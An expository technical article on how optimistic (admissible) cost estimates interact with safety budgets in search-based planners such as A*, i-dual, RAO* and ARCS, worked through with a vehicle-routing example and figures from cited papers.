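# Optimistic cost estimates and the risk of exploring unsafe plans in search-based agents

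## Search, admissible estimates and safety limits

A search-based agent is a program that decides what to do by examining possible courses of action in a model of its surroundings. There are usually far too many to examine them all, so the program estimates how much each unfinished one will still cost and examines the promising ones first. The classical methods guarantee the best plan if these estimates are optimistic, meaning that they never exceed the true cost. When the cost is travel time, optimism does little harm, because the program just examines some routes that turn out to be slow. But when the cost is damage or the chance of an accident, and the plan has to stay under a limit, an optimistic estimate makes some dangerous plans look acceptable, at least for a while.

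### Finding the cheapest plan

A search problem consists of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and actions that lead from one state to another at some cost. Take a supply vehicle that has to drive from a depot to a clinic, by way of either a ridge or a quarry. (The damage column matters only later.)

| Road | Minutes | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to ridge | 2 | 1 |
| Ridge to clinic | 6 | 1 |
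| Depot to quarry | 4 | 2 |
| Quarry to clinic | 3 | 4 |

The standard method for such problems is A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced and analysed in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. For each state it reaches, A* stores g, the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to that state, and h, a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost to a goal. It repeatedly selects the state with the lowest g + h. If that state is a goal, the search stops. Otherwise, A* expands the state, which means generating the states one action further on and calculating their g and h. Expansion is a step of computation that takes place before the vehicle leaves the depot.

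Suppose h is 4 minutes at the ridge and 3 at the quarry, perhaps calculated from the straight-line distance at top speed. Expanding the depot gives the ridge a sum of 2 + 4 = 6 and the quarry 4 + 3 = 7. A* therefore expands the ridge first and finds a complete plan that reaches the clinic in 8 minutes. The quarry's sum of 7 means a faster plan may exist, so A* continues searching. It expands the quarry and finds a 7-minute route to the clinic. No other state has a lower sum, so A* returns the quarry route.

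The true remaining times are 6 minutes from the ridge and 3 from the quarry, so neither estimate was too high. A heuristic that never exceeds the true lowest remaining cost, at any state, is admissible. (Hart and colleagues used the word for an algorithm that is sure to find the cheapest path; later writers moved it to the estimate.)

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let C be the cost of the cheapest plan, and suppose A* is about to return a plan that costs more than C. Follow the cheapest plan from the start, past the states that A* has already expanded at their true cost, and let n be the next state along. This state is waiting for expansion, and its g is already correct. Since h(n) is at most the true remaining cost,

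g(n) + h(n) ≤ C.

The goal that A* is about to return has a sum greater than C, so A* would have expanded n first, which contradicts the supposition. The search must also end, so Hart and colleagues assume that every action costs at least some fixed positive amount.

If the estimate at the quarry is raised from 3 to 5, the quarry's sum becomes 9, so A* selects the clinic first, at 8 minutes, and stops with the slower plan. An estimate that is too high can make A* miss the best plan, whereas one that is too low only causes extra expansions. Hart and colleagues deliberately accept the risk of a high estimate for road maps. They suggest adding the east–west and north–south distances instead of using the straight line, which usually, but not always, still gives the shortest route and often saves work. Setting h = 0 everywhere is admissible but gives the search no guidance. Higher admissible estimates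 generally mean fewer expansions. If the estimates are also consistent, meaning that h never drops from one state to another by more than the cost of travelling between them, then no algorithm with the same guarantee and the same information expands fewer states than A*, apart from ties.

A lower bound often comes from solving an easier problem. *STITCHER* (2025) presents a planner that joins short pieces of motion into a trajectory. Its lower bound on the time to the goal is the minimum time for a simple vehicle whose acceleration the controller sets directly. *STITCHER* proves that this time never exceeds the minimum for models in which the controller can set only the rate of change of acceleration or a higher derivative.

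### A second cost with a budget

The quarry route is the fastest, but it does 6 units of damage, while the ridge route does 2. Suppose the vehicle can take no more than 5. Time is then the primary cost, the quantity to minimise, and damage is a constraint cost with a budget of 5. Only the ridge route is feasible, meaning within budget. The quarry starts an unsafe branch, because every way of completing the journey from there exceeds the budget.

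A search can estimate a plan's total damage the same way it estimates total time, by adding the damage so far to a lower bound on the damage to come. At the quarry, the vehicle has taken 2 units of damage. If the lower bound for the rest is the exact figure, 4, the total of 6 exceeds the safety limit and the search can prune the branch, or discard it without examining it further. If the lower bound is only 1, the total is 3, which is within the limit, so the search keeps the unsafe branch.

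Real problems have several such costs. *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2016) describes a search-and-rescue drone that should miss as few targets as possible while keeping mission time, battery use and the probability of entering dangerous areas within limits.

### Uncertain outcomes

So far each action has had one possible result. Now suppose the road up to the ridge is icy. Each attempt to climb it takes 2 minutes and does 1 unit of damage, and half the time the vehicle slides back to the depot. Because the number of attempts can't be known beforehand, the agent needs a policy, a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, rather than a fixed list of actions.

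The usual model is the stochastic shortest path problem. It consists of a set of states with a start and one or more goals, actions with costs, and the probability of each outcome of each action; a solution is a policy with the lowest expected cost of reaching a goal. The constrained version adds further costs with budgets. In the notation of Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, C₀(π) is the expected primary cost of following policy π from the start, C₁(π) to Cₙ(π) are its expected constraint costs, and u₁ to uₙ are the budgets. The problem is to

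minimise C₀(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ uᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

A policy is feasible if it meets every budget. Each cost can have its own heuristic, which is now admissible if it never exceeds the lowest *expected* remaining cost. Trevizan and colleagues obtain such heuristics by ignoring all the costs but one and estimating that cost as in an ordinary, unconstrained problem.

When a safety limit applies to expected damage, the best policy may have to choose between routes at random. On the icy map, the vehicle needs two attempts at the ridge on average, so the ridge route has an expected time of 10 minutes and an expected damage of 3 units. The quarry route still takes 7 minutes and does 6 units of damage. A policy that takes the quarry route with probability 2/3, and the ridge route otherwise, has an expected damage of exactly 5 units, which is the limit, and an expected time of 8 minutes. No policy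 within the limit is faster. However, the vehicle takes the quarry route in two runs out of three on average, and each of those runs exceeds 5 units of damage.

Schmalz and Trevizan give a milder example, in which a commuter has one limit on expected spending and another on expected effort. The best policy tosses a coin to choose between running and taking a taxi. On average it meets both limits exactly, but running always exceeds the effort limit and taking a taxi always exceeds the spending limit.

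### Hard budgets, expected budgets and chance constraints

Whoever sets the limit therefore has to say what it applies to. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) catalogues seven versions of such a limit from research on agents that learn by trial and error. Three matter most for planning.

A hard budget requires total damage to stay within 5 on every run, with probability 1. Most people would understand a safety limit this way. No policy can meet this budget on the icy map, because the quarry always causes 6 damage and the agent can slide any number of times at the ridge. Trevizan and colleagues give such infeasibility as their reason for not using hard budgets. When a policy can return the agent to a state it has already visited, very long runs have some small probability, so a cap on every run makes most such problems infeasible.

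An expected budget limits the average damage over runs. It has the same mathematical form as the objective, so linear programming can handle both together, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. However, damage can still vary widely between runs. Since damage is never negative, an average of 5 allows damage of 10 on up to half the runs, or 50 on up to one run in ten. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the two kinds of budget on a small problem where an agent can either stop or repeat an action that earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. With a hard budget of 5, the best policy repeats the action five times and stops, so every run does 5 units of damage. With an expected budget of 5, the best policy continues with probability 5/6 at each step. The average damage is still 5, but this probability implies that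 about a third of runs end with more than 5 units.

A chance constraint limits the probability that something forbidden happens at any point in the run. A policy's execution risk is the probability that following it leads to a violation. If the vehicle always goes by the icy ridge, it exceeds 5 units only when the first four attempts all fail, which has a probability of 1/16, or about 6 percent. This policy satisfies a chance constraint of 10 percent but not one of 5 percent. *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) plans under such constraints for agents that cannot fully observe their own state, and uses a lower bound on execution risk to prune branches.

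An expected budget can enforce a chance constraint, but it is stricter than necessary. The probability of entering a forbidden state at least once is never more than the expected number of steps spent in forbidden states, so, as Wachi and colleagues show, a limit on the expected number enforces the same limit on the probability. A limit on the probability does not enforce the same limit on the expected number. For example, a policy with a 1 percent chance of driving into a flooded area and then being stuck there for 20 steps has an execution risk of 0.01 but an expected count of 0.2. A limit of 0.05 would allow this policy as a chance constraint but reject it as an expected budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate requirements because a suitable expected budget can imply a collision limit but is not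 equivalent to one.

### What "optimistic" and "exploring" can mean

So far, an optimistic estimate has meant one proven never to exceed the true cost, so it can err only by being too low. That proof applies only to the model. If part of the quarry road has washed out since the map was drawn, a valid lower bound on the old cost does not protect a vehicle that takes the road. Hart and colleagues already held that the investigator's first responsibility is to make sure the model represents the problem adequately.

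Many learning algorithms are optimistic by design in another way. To gather information, they add a bonus to the estimated value of each action they have rarely tried, and the bonus shrinks as the action is tried more often. The bonus applies whether or not the action is dangerous.

An estimate may also be too low by accident. A model trained on past drives might predict 2 units of damage for the road out of the quarry when the true figure is 4, because few of those drives went that way. Nobody has proved anything about this error, and the same model may overestimate damage elsewhere, in which case A* also loses its guarantee of finding an optimal plan.

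The term "safe" is misleading here because it refers to completeness, not to avoiding harm. Planning researchers call a heuristic safe if it declares a state a dead end only when no goal can be reached from it. A search using such a heuristic will not miss the only solution by discarding a state on the way to it. Every admissible heuristic is safe in this sense. A heuristic can also be safe if it estimates that the edge of a cliff is two minutes from the goal, provided some path leads from there to the goal.

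"Exploring an unsafe plan" can likewise describe events with very different consequences. If a search expands the quarry and later drops the branch, it has only used computing time and memory. If the planner returns the quarry route, its answer is wrong, but a dispatcher or a checking program can still catch the error before the vehicle leaves. The vehicle takes the damage only when it drives the route.

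In research on learning agents, exploration commonly means taking actions in the real environment or a simulator. Wachi and colleagues therefore distinguish algorithms that aim to respect the safety limit once training has converged from those that also guarantee it during training. They also note that an agent learning only from previously collected data poses no risk while it learns, because it takes no actions in the real environment.

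## Pruning with a lower bound on constraint cost

A lower bound on damage can save a lot of computing time by letting the search discard some unsafe branches early. Which branches it can discard depends on the kind of limit. A route that exceeds a hard budget is useless, but the same route can be part of the best policy if the budget limits only expected damage.

### Pruning under a hard budget

Let B be the budget, c(p) the constraint cost of an unfinished plan p, n the state where p ends, and h(n) a lower bound on the constraint cost from n to the goal. The search discards p if

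c(p) + h(n) > B.

This rule never loses a feasible plan. Suppose a feasible plan starts with p and continues with r. Its total cost is within budget, so c(p) + c(r) ≤ B. Since h(n) is a lower bound on every way of finishing from n, h(n) ≤ c(r). Therefore c(p) + h(n) ≤ B, and the search keeps p. (The inequality in the rule has to be strict, because a plan that costs exactly B is still feasible.)

A branch can pass the test and still be unsafe. On the original map, without ice, this happens at the quarry when the lower bound there is only 1. The search detects the error when it reaches the clinic, where no cost remains, so h is 0 and the sum is the plan's actual damage in the model. A search that also applies the test to finished plans never returns an infeasible one.

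Overestimates do more harm. If the planner estimates the remaining damage from the ridge as 5 instead of 1, the sum there is 1 + 5 = 6, so the search discards the only feasible plan and reports that none exists.

The rule applies to unfinished plans rather than to states. Ordinary A* keeps only the lowest-cost path to each state, but under a damage budget, the fastest path to a junction may already have done too much damage to be of use. The search therefore has to keep slower, less damaging paths to the same junction, and can drop a path only if another is at least as good in both time and damage. In operations research this is the resource constrained shortest path problem. Ahmadi, Raith and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Constrained Pathfinding with Enhanced Bidirectional A* Search*, use an A* search from both ends of the route and report that better pruning can make it two or more orders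 of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

With a single constraint cost and a known map, a planner can calculate the exact lowest remaining damage for every state by searching backwards from the goal. Every unfinished plan that survives pruning then has at least one feasible completion. This no longer holds with two or more budgets. Suppose the vehicle stands at a junction with 3 units of damage and 3 of fuel left in its budgets. One road does 1 unit of damage and uses 5 of fuel, and the other does 5 units of damage and uses 1 of fuel. The lowest remaining damage and the lowest remaining fuel use are both 1, so the plan passes both tests, but neither road fits both budgets.

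*Algorithms for Non-Linear and Stochastic Resource Constrained Shortest Paths* (2015) finds that such bounds get weaker as the number of constraints grows, and describes two remedies. The first is to group the possible completions into clusters, calculate a separate bound for each, and discard the branch if every cluster fails. At the junction, each road can be its own cluster, and both fail. The second is to ignore completions that are too slow to beat the best plan found so far, so that a gentle road that is too slow no longer lowers the damage bound.

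### Expected budgets and the i-dual algorithm

On the icy map, the quarry route still does 6 units of damage, but the best policy under an expected budget of 5 takes it in two runs out of three. A search that discarded the quarry because 6 exceeds 5 would miss this policy. Trevizan and colleagues observe that a budget on expected cost restricts policies rather than states. Their algorithm, i-dual, therefore applies its lower bounds to whole policies. They present it as the first heuristic search algorithm for constrained stochastic shortest path problems.

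i-dual describes a policy by its occupation measures. The occupation measure x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during a run. These are the figures for the best policy on the icy map:

| Action | Expected number of times | Minutes each time | Damage each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt the climb to the ridge | 2/3 | 2 | 1 |
| Drive from ridge to clinic | 1/3 | 6 | 1 |
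| Drive from depot to quarry | 2/3 | 4 | 2 |
| Drive from quarry to clinic | 2/3 | 3 | 4 |

Multiplying and adding gives 8 minutes and 5 units of damage. The occupation measures must balance, meaning that the agent leaves each state as often as it enters it, except that it leaves the start one extra time and ends at a goal once. Any set of non-negative numbers that balances describes a policy that chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for all actions in s. At the depot both figures are 2/3, so the vehicle chooses each road with probability 1/2, and chooses again whenever it slides back. Under this policy, it reaches the quarry in two thirds of runs.

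Because each expected cost is a plain weighted sum of the occupation measures, linear programming can find the best policy. The more usual formulation has as its unknowns the expected costs from each state. With budgets, it has to multiply these by the unknown action probabilities, which makes the problem non-convex and intractable for all but the smallest cases. A linear program over occupation measures avoids this, but in its full form it must include every state the agent could reach. i-dual starts with a small part of the problem instead and enlarges it where necessary:

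1. Begin with the start state alone, not yet expanded.
2. Expand every unexpanded state that the current policy can reach, and add the new successors.
3. Treat each state that is still unexpanded as an artificial goal. A run that arrives there ends, and incurs the heuristic estimate of every remaining cost.
4. Solve the linear program to find the best policy for this partial problem.
5. If the policy has any chance of reaching an artificial goal, go back to step 2. Otherwise, return the policy.

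Write in(g) for the expected number of arrivals at an artificial goal g, and H₀(g), H₁(g) and so on for the heuristic estimates there. Leaving dead ends aside for the moment, the linear program in step 4 is to

minimise Σ x(s, a) C₀(s, a) + Σ in(g) H₀(g)

subject to the balance conditions and, for each constraint cost j,

Σ x(s, a) Cⱼ(s, a) + Σ in(g) Hⱼ(g) ≤ uⱼ.

The last line, the constraint row, adds the policy's cost in the expanded part of the problem to the estimated cost beyond that part, as the hard-budget rule does for a single plan.

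Suppose the estimated remaining time is still 4 minutes at the ridge and 3 at the quarry, and the estimated remaining damage is 1 unit at each. After i-dual expands the depot, the ridge appears to take 8 minutes (two attempts of 2 minutes each, plus 4) and the quarry 7. Both appear to do 3 units of damage, so the linear program always chooses the quarry. i-dual then expands the quarry and finds that this route does 6 units of damage. The constraint row now limits the quarry to two runs in three, and the rest go to the ridge. i-dual expands the ridge and finds that the remaining time there is 6 minutes, not 4. The next policy reaches no artificial goal, so i-dual returns it, with an average of 8 minutes and 5 units of damage. If the damage estimate at the quarry had been the exact value of 4 units, the first linear program would already have limited the quarry to two runs in three, saving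 a round.

Any policy that i-dual returns is feasible, whatever heuristics the algorithm uses. When it stops, in(g) is zero for every artificial goal, so the estimates add nothing to the constraint row, which then contains only the costs in the model.

If all the heuristics are admissible, the policy is also optimal. Any other feasible policy can be cut off wherever it first reaches an artificial goal. The estimates there are no higher than the true remaining costs, so the shortened policy satisfies the constraint row, and its primary cost in the partial problem is no higher than the full policy's true primary cost. Because the shortened policy is a feasible solution to the linear program, the policy the program returned has a primary cost at least as low.

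If the heuristic for the primary cost is the only one that overestimates, i-dual still finds a feasible policy whenever one exists, but perhaps not the best one. If a heuristic for a constraint cost overestimates, i-dual may find no policy even when a feasible one exists. Suppose the estimate of the remaining damage at the ridge is 10 instead of 1. The ridge route then appears to do 2 + 10 = 12 units of damage, so the linear program chooses the quarry. Once i-dual has expanded the quarry and found that it does 6 units, every mixture of the two routes appears to exceed the limit of 5. The linear program then has no solution, although always taking the ridge does only 3 units of damage on average.

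The same mistake at the quarry would have been harmless. With an estimate of 10 there, the quarry route appears to do 12 units and the ridge route 3, so the linear program still sends the vehicle to the quarry in two runs out of nine. I-dual then expands the quarry and replaces the estimate with the true figure. Whether an overestimate hides a solution therefore depends on which other routes the policy can mix with the overestimated one. In some of their experiments, Trevizan and colleagues deliberately use a heuristic that can overestimate, because it eliminates infeasible policies sooner.

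Dead ends need separate treatment, since a run that enters one never reaches a goal. i-dual ends such a run and adds a fixed penalty to both the primary cost and the constraint costs. Trevizan and colleagues set the penalty at 1,000 in their experiments. With a damage budget of 5, this penalty limits the probability of reaching a dead end to at most 0.5 percent, so it acts as an unstated chance constraint. Whoever sets the budget should choose the penalty with this in mind. Trevizan and colleagues also outline a version without penalties, which first finds the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal within the budgets, then minimises the primary cost with that probability as a further constraint.

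A dispatcher may not want a vehicle that chooses its route partly at random, and Trevizan and colleagues acknowledge that people may find deterministic policies easier to understand and trust. i-dual could search for deterministic policies by solving a mixed-integer program instead of a linear one, but finding the best one is NP-complete, whereas finding the best randomised policy takes polynomial time. On the icy map, the best deterministic policy always takes the ridge and needs 10 minutes on average, compared with 8 for the best randomised policy.

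### Chance constraints and the RAO* algorithm

RAO*, the algorithm of Santana and colleagues, represents the agent's uncertainty about its own state as a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the agent might be in. The agent updates the belief after every action and observation. A problem with this kind of uncertainty is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). RAO* starts from the current belief and builds a tree of future beliefs, which branches on each action and then on each possible observation. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which considers RAO* as a high-level planner for cars, explains that the algorithm uses an estimate of value to guide the search towards good policies, in addition to its lower bound on risk.

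Let er(b) be a policy's execution risk from belief b onwards, and r(b) the probability that the agent is already in a forbidden state at b. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, restate the calculation that Santana and colleagues use. With a finite set of observations, it is

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) Σ pᵢ er(bᵢ),

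where pᵢ is the probability of observation i, given that the agent is not yet in a forbidden state, and bᵢ is the belief that follows. The factor 1 − r(b) prevents the formula from counting runs twice if they have already gone wrong.

The recursion can be applied to the icy ridge if the state includes the damage so far. After four slides back to the depot, the vehicle is certain to exceed 5 units, so its execution risk is 1. After three slides, the risk is 1/2, because one more attempt succeeds half the time. The risk is 1/4 after two slides, 1/8 after one, and 1/16 at the start, which matches the figure found earlier.

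Now suppose the execution risk at b must not exceed Δ. Rearranging the formula gives the most risk that the policy can take after observation i:

er(bᵢ) ≤ (1/pᵢ) [ (Δ − r(b)) / (1 − r(b)) − Σ pⱼ er(bⱼ) ],

where the sum covers the other observations. The right-hand side is the allowance for outcome i. Unlikely outcomes can have large allowances, because the formula divides by their probability. (If r(b) is 1, the division by 1 − r(b) fails, but the agent has certainly violated the constraint, so the planner prunes the action that led there.)

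During the search, the planner does not know the true risks of the other outcomes, so it uses lower bounds instead. This can make the allowance too high but never too low. If even a lower bound on er(bᵢ) exceeds the allowance, no policy that takes the action can meet the limit. The planner must then prune the whole action, since an agent can choose its actions but not their outcomes.

With a 5 percent risk limit on the icy map, the planner can use a simple lower bound on execution risk, which is 1 when the damage so far plus the least possible remaining damage exceeds 5 units, and 0 otherwise. A successful early climb has a bound of 0, so the allowance after one slide is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10. It doubles with each further slide and reaches 0.80 after the fourth. The vehicle then has 4 units of damage and will take at least 2 more on the way to the clinic, so the bound of 1 exceeds the allowance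 and the planner prunes the fourth attempt. The quarry road fails the test at every stage, so no action remains after three slides. The planner therefore prunes the third attempt, then the earlier ones, and concludes that no policy meets the limit. If it had used the exact risk of 1/16 as its lower bound, it would have pruned the climb at the start. Under a 10 percent limit, the allowance after the fourth slide is 1.60, so the planner correctly keeps the climb.

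Santana and colleagues suggest an equally simple "myopic" heuristic. According to *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018), it sets the risk of following an unexplored branch to 0. This lower bound is always valid, but the search can detect a danger only after expanding the branch far enough to reach it.

An action can pass the test and still be unsafe. Suppose a vehicle with a risk limit of 10 percent can drive up to an old bridge, which will look sound with probability 0.8 and damaged with probability 0.2. The lower bounds on the risk after each outcome are 0.05 and 0.10, respectively. The allowance if the bridge looks sound is (0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10) / 0.8 = 0.10, and if it looks damaged, (0.10 − 0.8 × 0.05) / 0.2 = 0.30. If the lowest true risks are exactly 0.10 and 0.30, each outcome is within its allowance, but the total risk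 is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14. The total exceeds the limit because each allowance was calculated from the other outcome's lower bound, which is less than its true risk. As Zhitnikov and Indelman point out, the pruning condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the planner still has to check every action that passes it.

*Vulcan* (2018), which presents a competing algorithm, reports that RAO* solves very large problems quickly when it has effective heuristics, but that these can be hard to develop for a poorly known environment. In the worst case, RAO* has to recalculate the optimal policy whenever it adds states, and may enumerate every possible policy.

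i-dual can handle some chance constraints too. If a run ends as soon as a violation occurs, the number of violations is either 0 or 1, and its expected value equals the probability of a violation. The chance constraint is then an expected budget like any other. i-dual may return a randomised policy for it, whereas RAO* considers only deterministic ones.

### When the limit applies only at the start

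An expected budget or a chance constraint usually applies to the whole policy, as evaluated before the agent sets out. The agent can therefore meet the limit and still behave recklessly later. On the icy map with a chance constraint of 10 percent, a vehicle that has slid back four times will exceed 5 units of damage whatever it does, so the constraint no longer gives it a reason to limit further damage. The fastest deterministic policy then switches to the quarry, for a total of 10 units instead of an expected 7 by the ridge. The policy's execution risk is still 1/16, and the switch saves about 11 seconds on average over all runs.

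Expected budgets have the same weakness. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that has to drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50 percent chance of being rocky, and rocks do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B has no rocks. The budget is 5 units of expected damage, and before choosing, the rover gets a sensor reading that is right 80 percent of the time. If the reading indicates rocks in tunnel A, the expected damage there is 8. The optimal policy enters it anyway, because the expected damage after a clear reading is only 2, the two readings are equally likely, and the average of 5 meets the budget.

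Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". It comes from how the problem is posed, so neither a better algorithm nor a ban on randomised policies fixes it. Replanning after the reading makes the rover avoid tunnel A, but it can leave the rover worse off than a sound plan from the start. In a simplified version of the cave, always choosing A earns a reward of 12, and bypassing the tunnels earns 10. Heading for the tunnels and replanning after bad news earns less than 10 on average.

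Zhitnikov and Indelman give a similar example for chance constraints. An agent must stay safe with a probability of at least 0.7. After its next action it will make one of three equally likely observations, which leave it safe with probability 0.1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.7, so the action passes, although one of the three observations leaves a 90 percent chance of harm. They propose applying the threshold to each future belief separately, and limiting the probability of observation sequences in which any belief falls below it. For this constraint they derive a pruning test and prove that it is necessary and sufficient, so the planner does not have to check surviving actions again.

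Another objection to an ordinary chance constraint is that it gets harder to meet as the planning horizon grows. An agent with a 1 percent risk at each step has a risk of about 40 percent over 50 steps. This is a weaker objection, because someone who sets a limit for a whole journey presumably wants the risk to add up.

Ho and colleagues respond to the cave problem by applying the budget again at every point the agent may reach. The remaining budget, d, starts at the full budget and falls after each action by the damage the agent expected from that action given its observations so far. (Their version also gives less weight to later costs, which rescales d at every step.) From each belief the agent can reach, the policy's expected remaining damage must be at most d. After a bad reading the rover still has d = 5, so it may not enter a tunnel with an expected damage of 8. Low expected damage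 in one run can no longer offset high expected damage in another. The policy also doesn't need to randomize, since Ho and colleagues prove that a deterministic optimal policy always exists if any policy meets the limits.

The rover can still exceed its budget through bad luck. After a clear reading it may take tunnel A, where the expected damage is 2, but one time in five there are rocks and the damage is 10. If the agent could fully observe its state, the expected damage so far would equal the actual damage, and the recursive limit would become a hard budget that no policy on the icy map could meet.

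The stricter rule sometimes reduces the reward considerably. In a test with three tunnels, an existing algorithm for ordinary constrained POMDPs earned 1.61 on average but broke the recursive limit in 50 percent of runs. ARCS, the algorithm of Ho and colleagues, never broke it and earned 1.03. In one problem where a rover collects rock samples, the rewards differed only slightly. The existing algorithm earned 11.98 and broke the limit in 41 percent of runs, while ARCS earned 11.77 and never broke it. Replanning at every step reduced the existing algorithm's violations in the tunnels to 31 percent, but in a smaller rock-sampling problem it raised them from 51 to 78 percent.

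Ho and colleagues call a policy "admissible" if it meets the limit at every point, and they call d the "admissible cost bound". Neither use is related to admissible heuristics.

ARCS stores d at each belief in its search tree, together with a lower bound on the expected damage from there. It calculates this bound by minimising damage without regard to reward, and discards the belief if the bound exceeds d. This is the hard-budget rule with the cost so far subtracted from the budget and expected damage in place of actual damage. Because every belief has its own limit, ARCS, unlike RAO*, does not have to calculate how much risk the other outcomes leave available. It discards an action if it discards any of that action's outcomes, and a belief if no actions remain there. Ho and colleagues prove that this pruning never removes an optimal policy.

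A lower bound can justify discarding a branch but not accepting it, so ARCS also calculates an upper bound. ARCS finds a policy that comes close to the lowest possible damage, and accepts a branch only if it can prove that this policy stays within d from there on. Any policy that ARCS returns when it finishes therefore meets the limit at every point, and its reward is within a chosen margin of the best possible. But the upper bound can be too high, in which case the search may run forever even though a suitable policy exists.

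## When a low estimate leads the search into unsafe branches

A search that prunes with a lower bound may drop an unsafe branch immediately or keep it for thousands of expansions, depending on how far the estimate falls below the branch's true cost and how far that cost exceeds the budget.

### How long an unsafe branch survives

Let h*(n) be the true lowest remaining constraint cost from state n, so that the error of the estimate is h*(n) − h(n). The overrun of an unfinished plan p that ends at n is the amount by which even its least damaging completion exceeds the budget:

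overrun = c(p) + h*(n) − B.

The search prunes p if c(p) + h(n) > B. Since h(n) is h*(n) minus the error, this is the same as

error < overrun.

On the map without ice, the quarry route does 6 units of damage, which exceeds the budget of 5 by 1. The true value at the quarry is 4, so a lower bound of 1 has an error of 3, and the search keeps the branch. It also keeps the branch with a bound of 3, because the error of 1 is not smaller than the overrun.

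Slightly unsafe branches therefore survive longest. Suppose the budget is 20 and every estimate is 20 percent below the true remaining damage. The error shrinks as a plan nears the goal, while the overrun stays the same as long as the plan follows its least damaging completion. The search then prunes three branches at very different points:

| True total damage | Overrun | Error at the start | Damage so far when pruned |
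|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 24 | 4 | 4.8 | Just over 4 |
| 21 | 1 | 4.2 | Just over 16 |

The harm from a small overrun depends on what the budget represents. One extra unit of scratched paint is a minor problem, but if the budget is the load at which an axle breaks, a plan that exceeds it by 1 is as bad as one that exceeds it by 10.

Under an expected budget, i-dual tests whole policies, so an over-budget policy passes if the errors at its artificial goals, each multiplied by the expected number of arrivals there, add up to at least the overrun. An error at a rarely visited state usually has little effect, but such states can also be the most damaging. If one run in a hundred enters a flooded tunnel that does at least 500 units of damage, a bound of 0 there leaves out at least 5 units of expected damage, enough to use up the vehicle's entire budget.

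### Dangerous shortcuts

In the algorithms described so far, the constraint cost can rule out a branch but usually doesn't affect the order of the search. With a budget of 5, plans with estimated total damage of 0.1 and 4.9 both pass, and the search picks whichever looks faster. If the fast routes are the dangerous ones, it examines them first.

Suppose two corridors lead to the goal and the budget is 10:

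| Corridor | Steps | Time per step | Constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 0 until the last step, which costs 12 |
| Slow | 10 | 2 | 0.5 per step |

The slow corridor has a total constraint cost of 5 and is the only feasible route. If the time estimates are exact, every state in the fast corridor has an estimated total time of 10, and every state in the slow corridor has an estimated total time of 20. The search therefore expands the whole fast corridor first, unless the constraint bound stops it.

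With a bound of 0, the search expands all nine states between the start and the goal, and finds the cost of 12 only when it generates the last step. A bound of 8 at each of those states is closer to the true cost, but its error of 4 exceeds the overrun of 2, so the search still expands all nine needlessly. A bound of 12 prunes the corridor at its first state, so the search expands none of them. In this example, raising the bound makes no difference until it exceeds 10, when the search skips all nine states.

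A branch is hardest to prune when its damage comes late. If the fast corridor instead cost 1.2 at every step, a search with a bound of 0 would make eight useless expansions, because the cost so far first exceeds 10 at the ninth state. With a bound of two thirds of the true remaining cost, the same proportion as 8 out of 12, the search would prune the branch at the sixth state, after five useless expansions.

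Nine expansions take almost no time, but a real danger zone is rarely a single line of states. If every state in the fast corridor had two successors, with the same times and the same costly last step, the nine levels would contain 511 states. Twenty levels would contain more than a million. All of them look faster than the slow corridor, so the search has to expand them all before any state in the slow corridor.

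A planner can avoid this by including risk in the quantity that orders the search. Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026), in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, do so for a robot in a simulated warehouse, where contact with a moving obstacle ends the run. To the cost of each step they add

λ × (−log(1 − p)),

where p is the estimated probability of contact during that step. Along a route, these logarithms add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of getting through without contact. The multiplier λ rises after a run with contact and falls after a run without. With no limit, 30.7 percent of runs ended in contact. With a limit of 2 percent, 1.1 percent did, while the average cost rose from about 22 to 34. However, the method meets the limit only on average over time, and Arief and colleagues note that individual instances could violate it at intermediate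 limits.

### Errors that loosen the limit elsewhere

In RAO*, a low estimate for one outcome can let an unsafe plan survive under another, as at the old bridge. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes and the total risk must not exceed 0.10. After the second outcome, the lowest possible risk is 0.18, but the planner estimates it at 0. The allowance for the first outcome is then

(0.10 − 0.5 × 0) / 0.5 = 0.20.

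With the correct figure, it would be

(0.10 − 0.5 × 0.18) / 0.5 = 0.02.

Suppose a plan has two equally likely outcomes, with a risk of 0.15 after the first and 0.18 after the second. The plan passes the test, although its total risk is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.165. The planner may know the first risk exactly, in which case the whole error comes from the second outcome, which it has not yet examined.

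The survival rule still holds if applied to the action as a whole. The error in the total is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, which is larger than the overrun of 0.165 − 0.10 = 0.065, so the plan survives. When the search expands the second outcome and finds that its risk is 0.18, the allowance for the first outcome falls to 0.02. The planner then has to discard its plan for the first outcome and look for a safer one.

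Unlikely outcomes, which can have large allowances anyway, are especially vulnerable to underestimates of the risk after other outcomes. Suppose the first of two outcomes has a probability of 0.1, and the planner estimates the risk after the second at 0 instead of 0.05. This small error raises the allowance for the first outcome from 0.55 to 1. Every plan then passes the test there, even one certain to end in an accident. Under the recursive limit of Ho and colleagues, an error affects only the branch in which it occurs.

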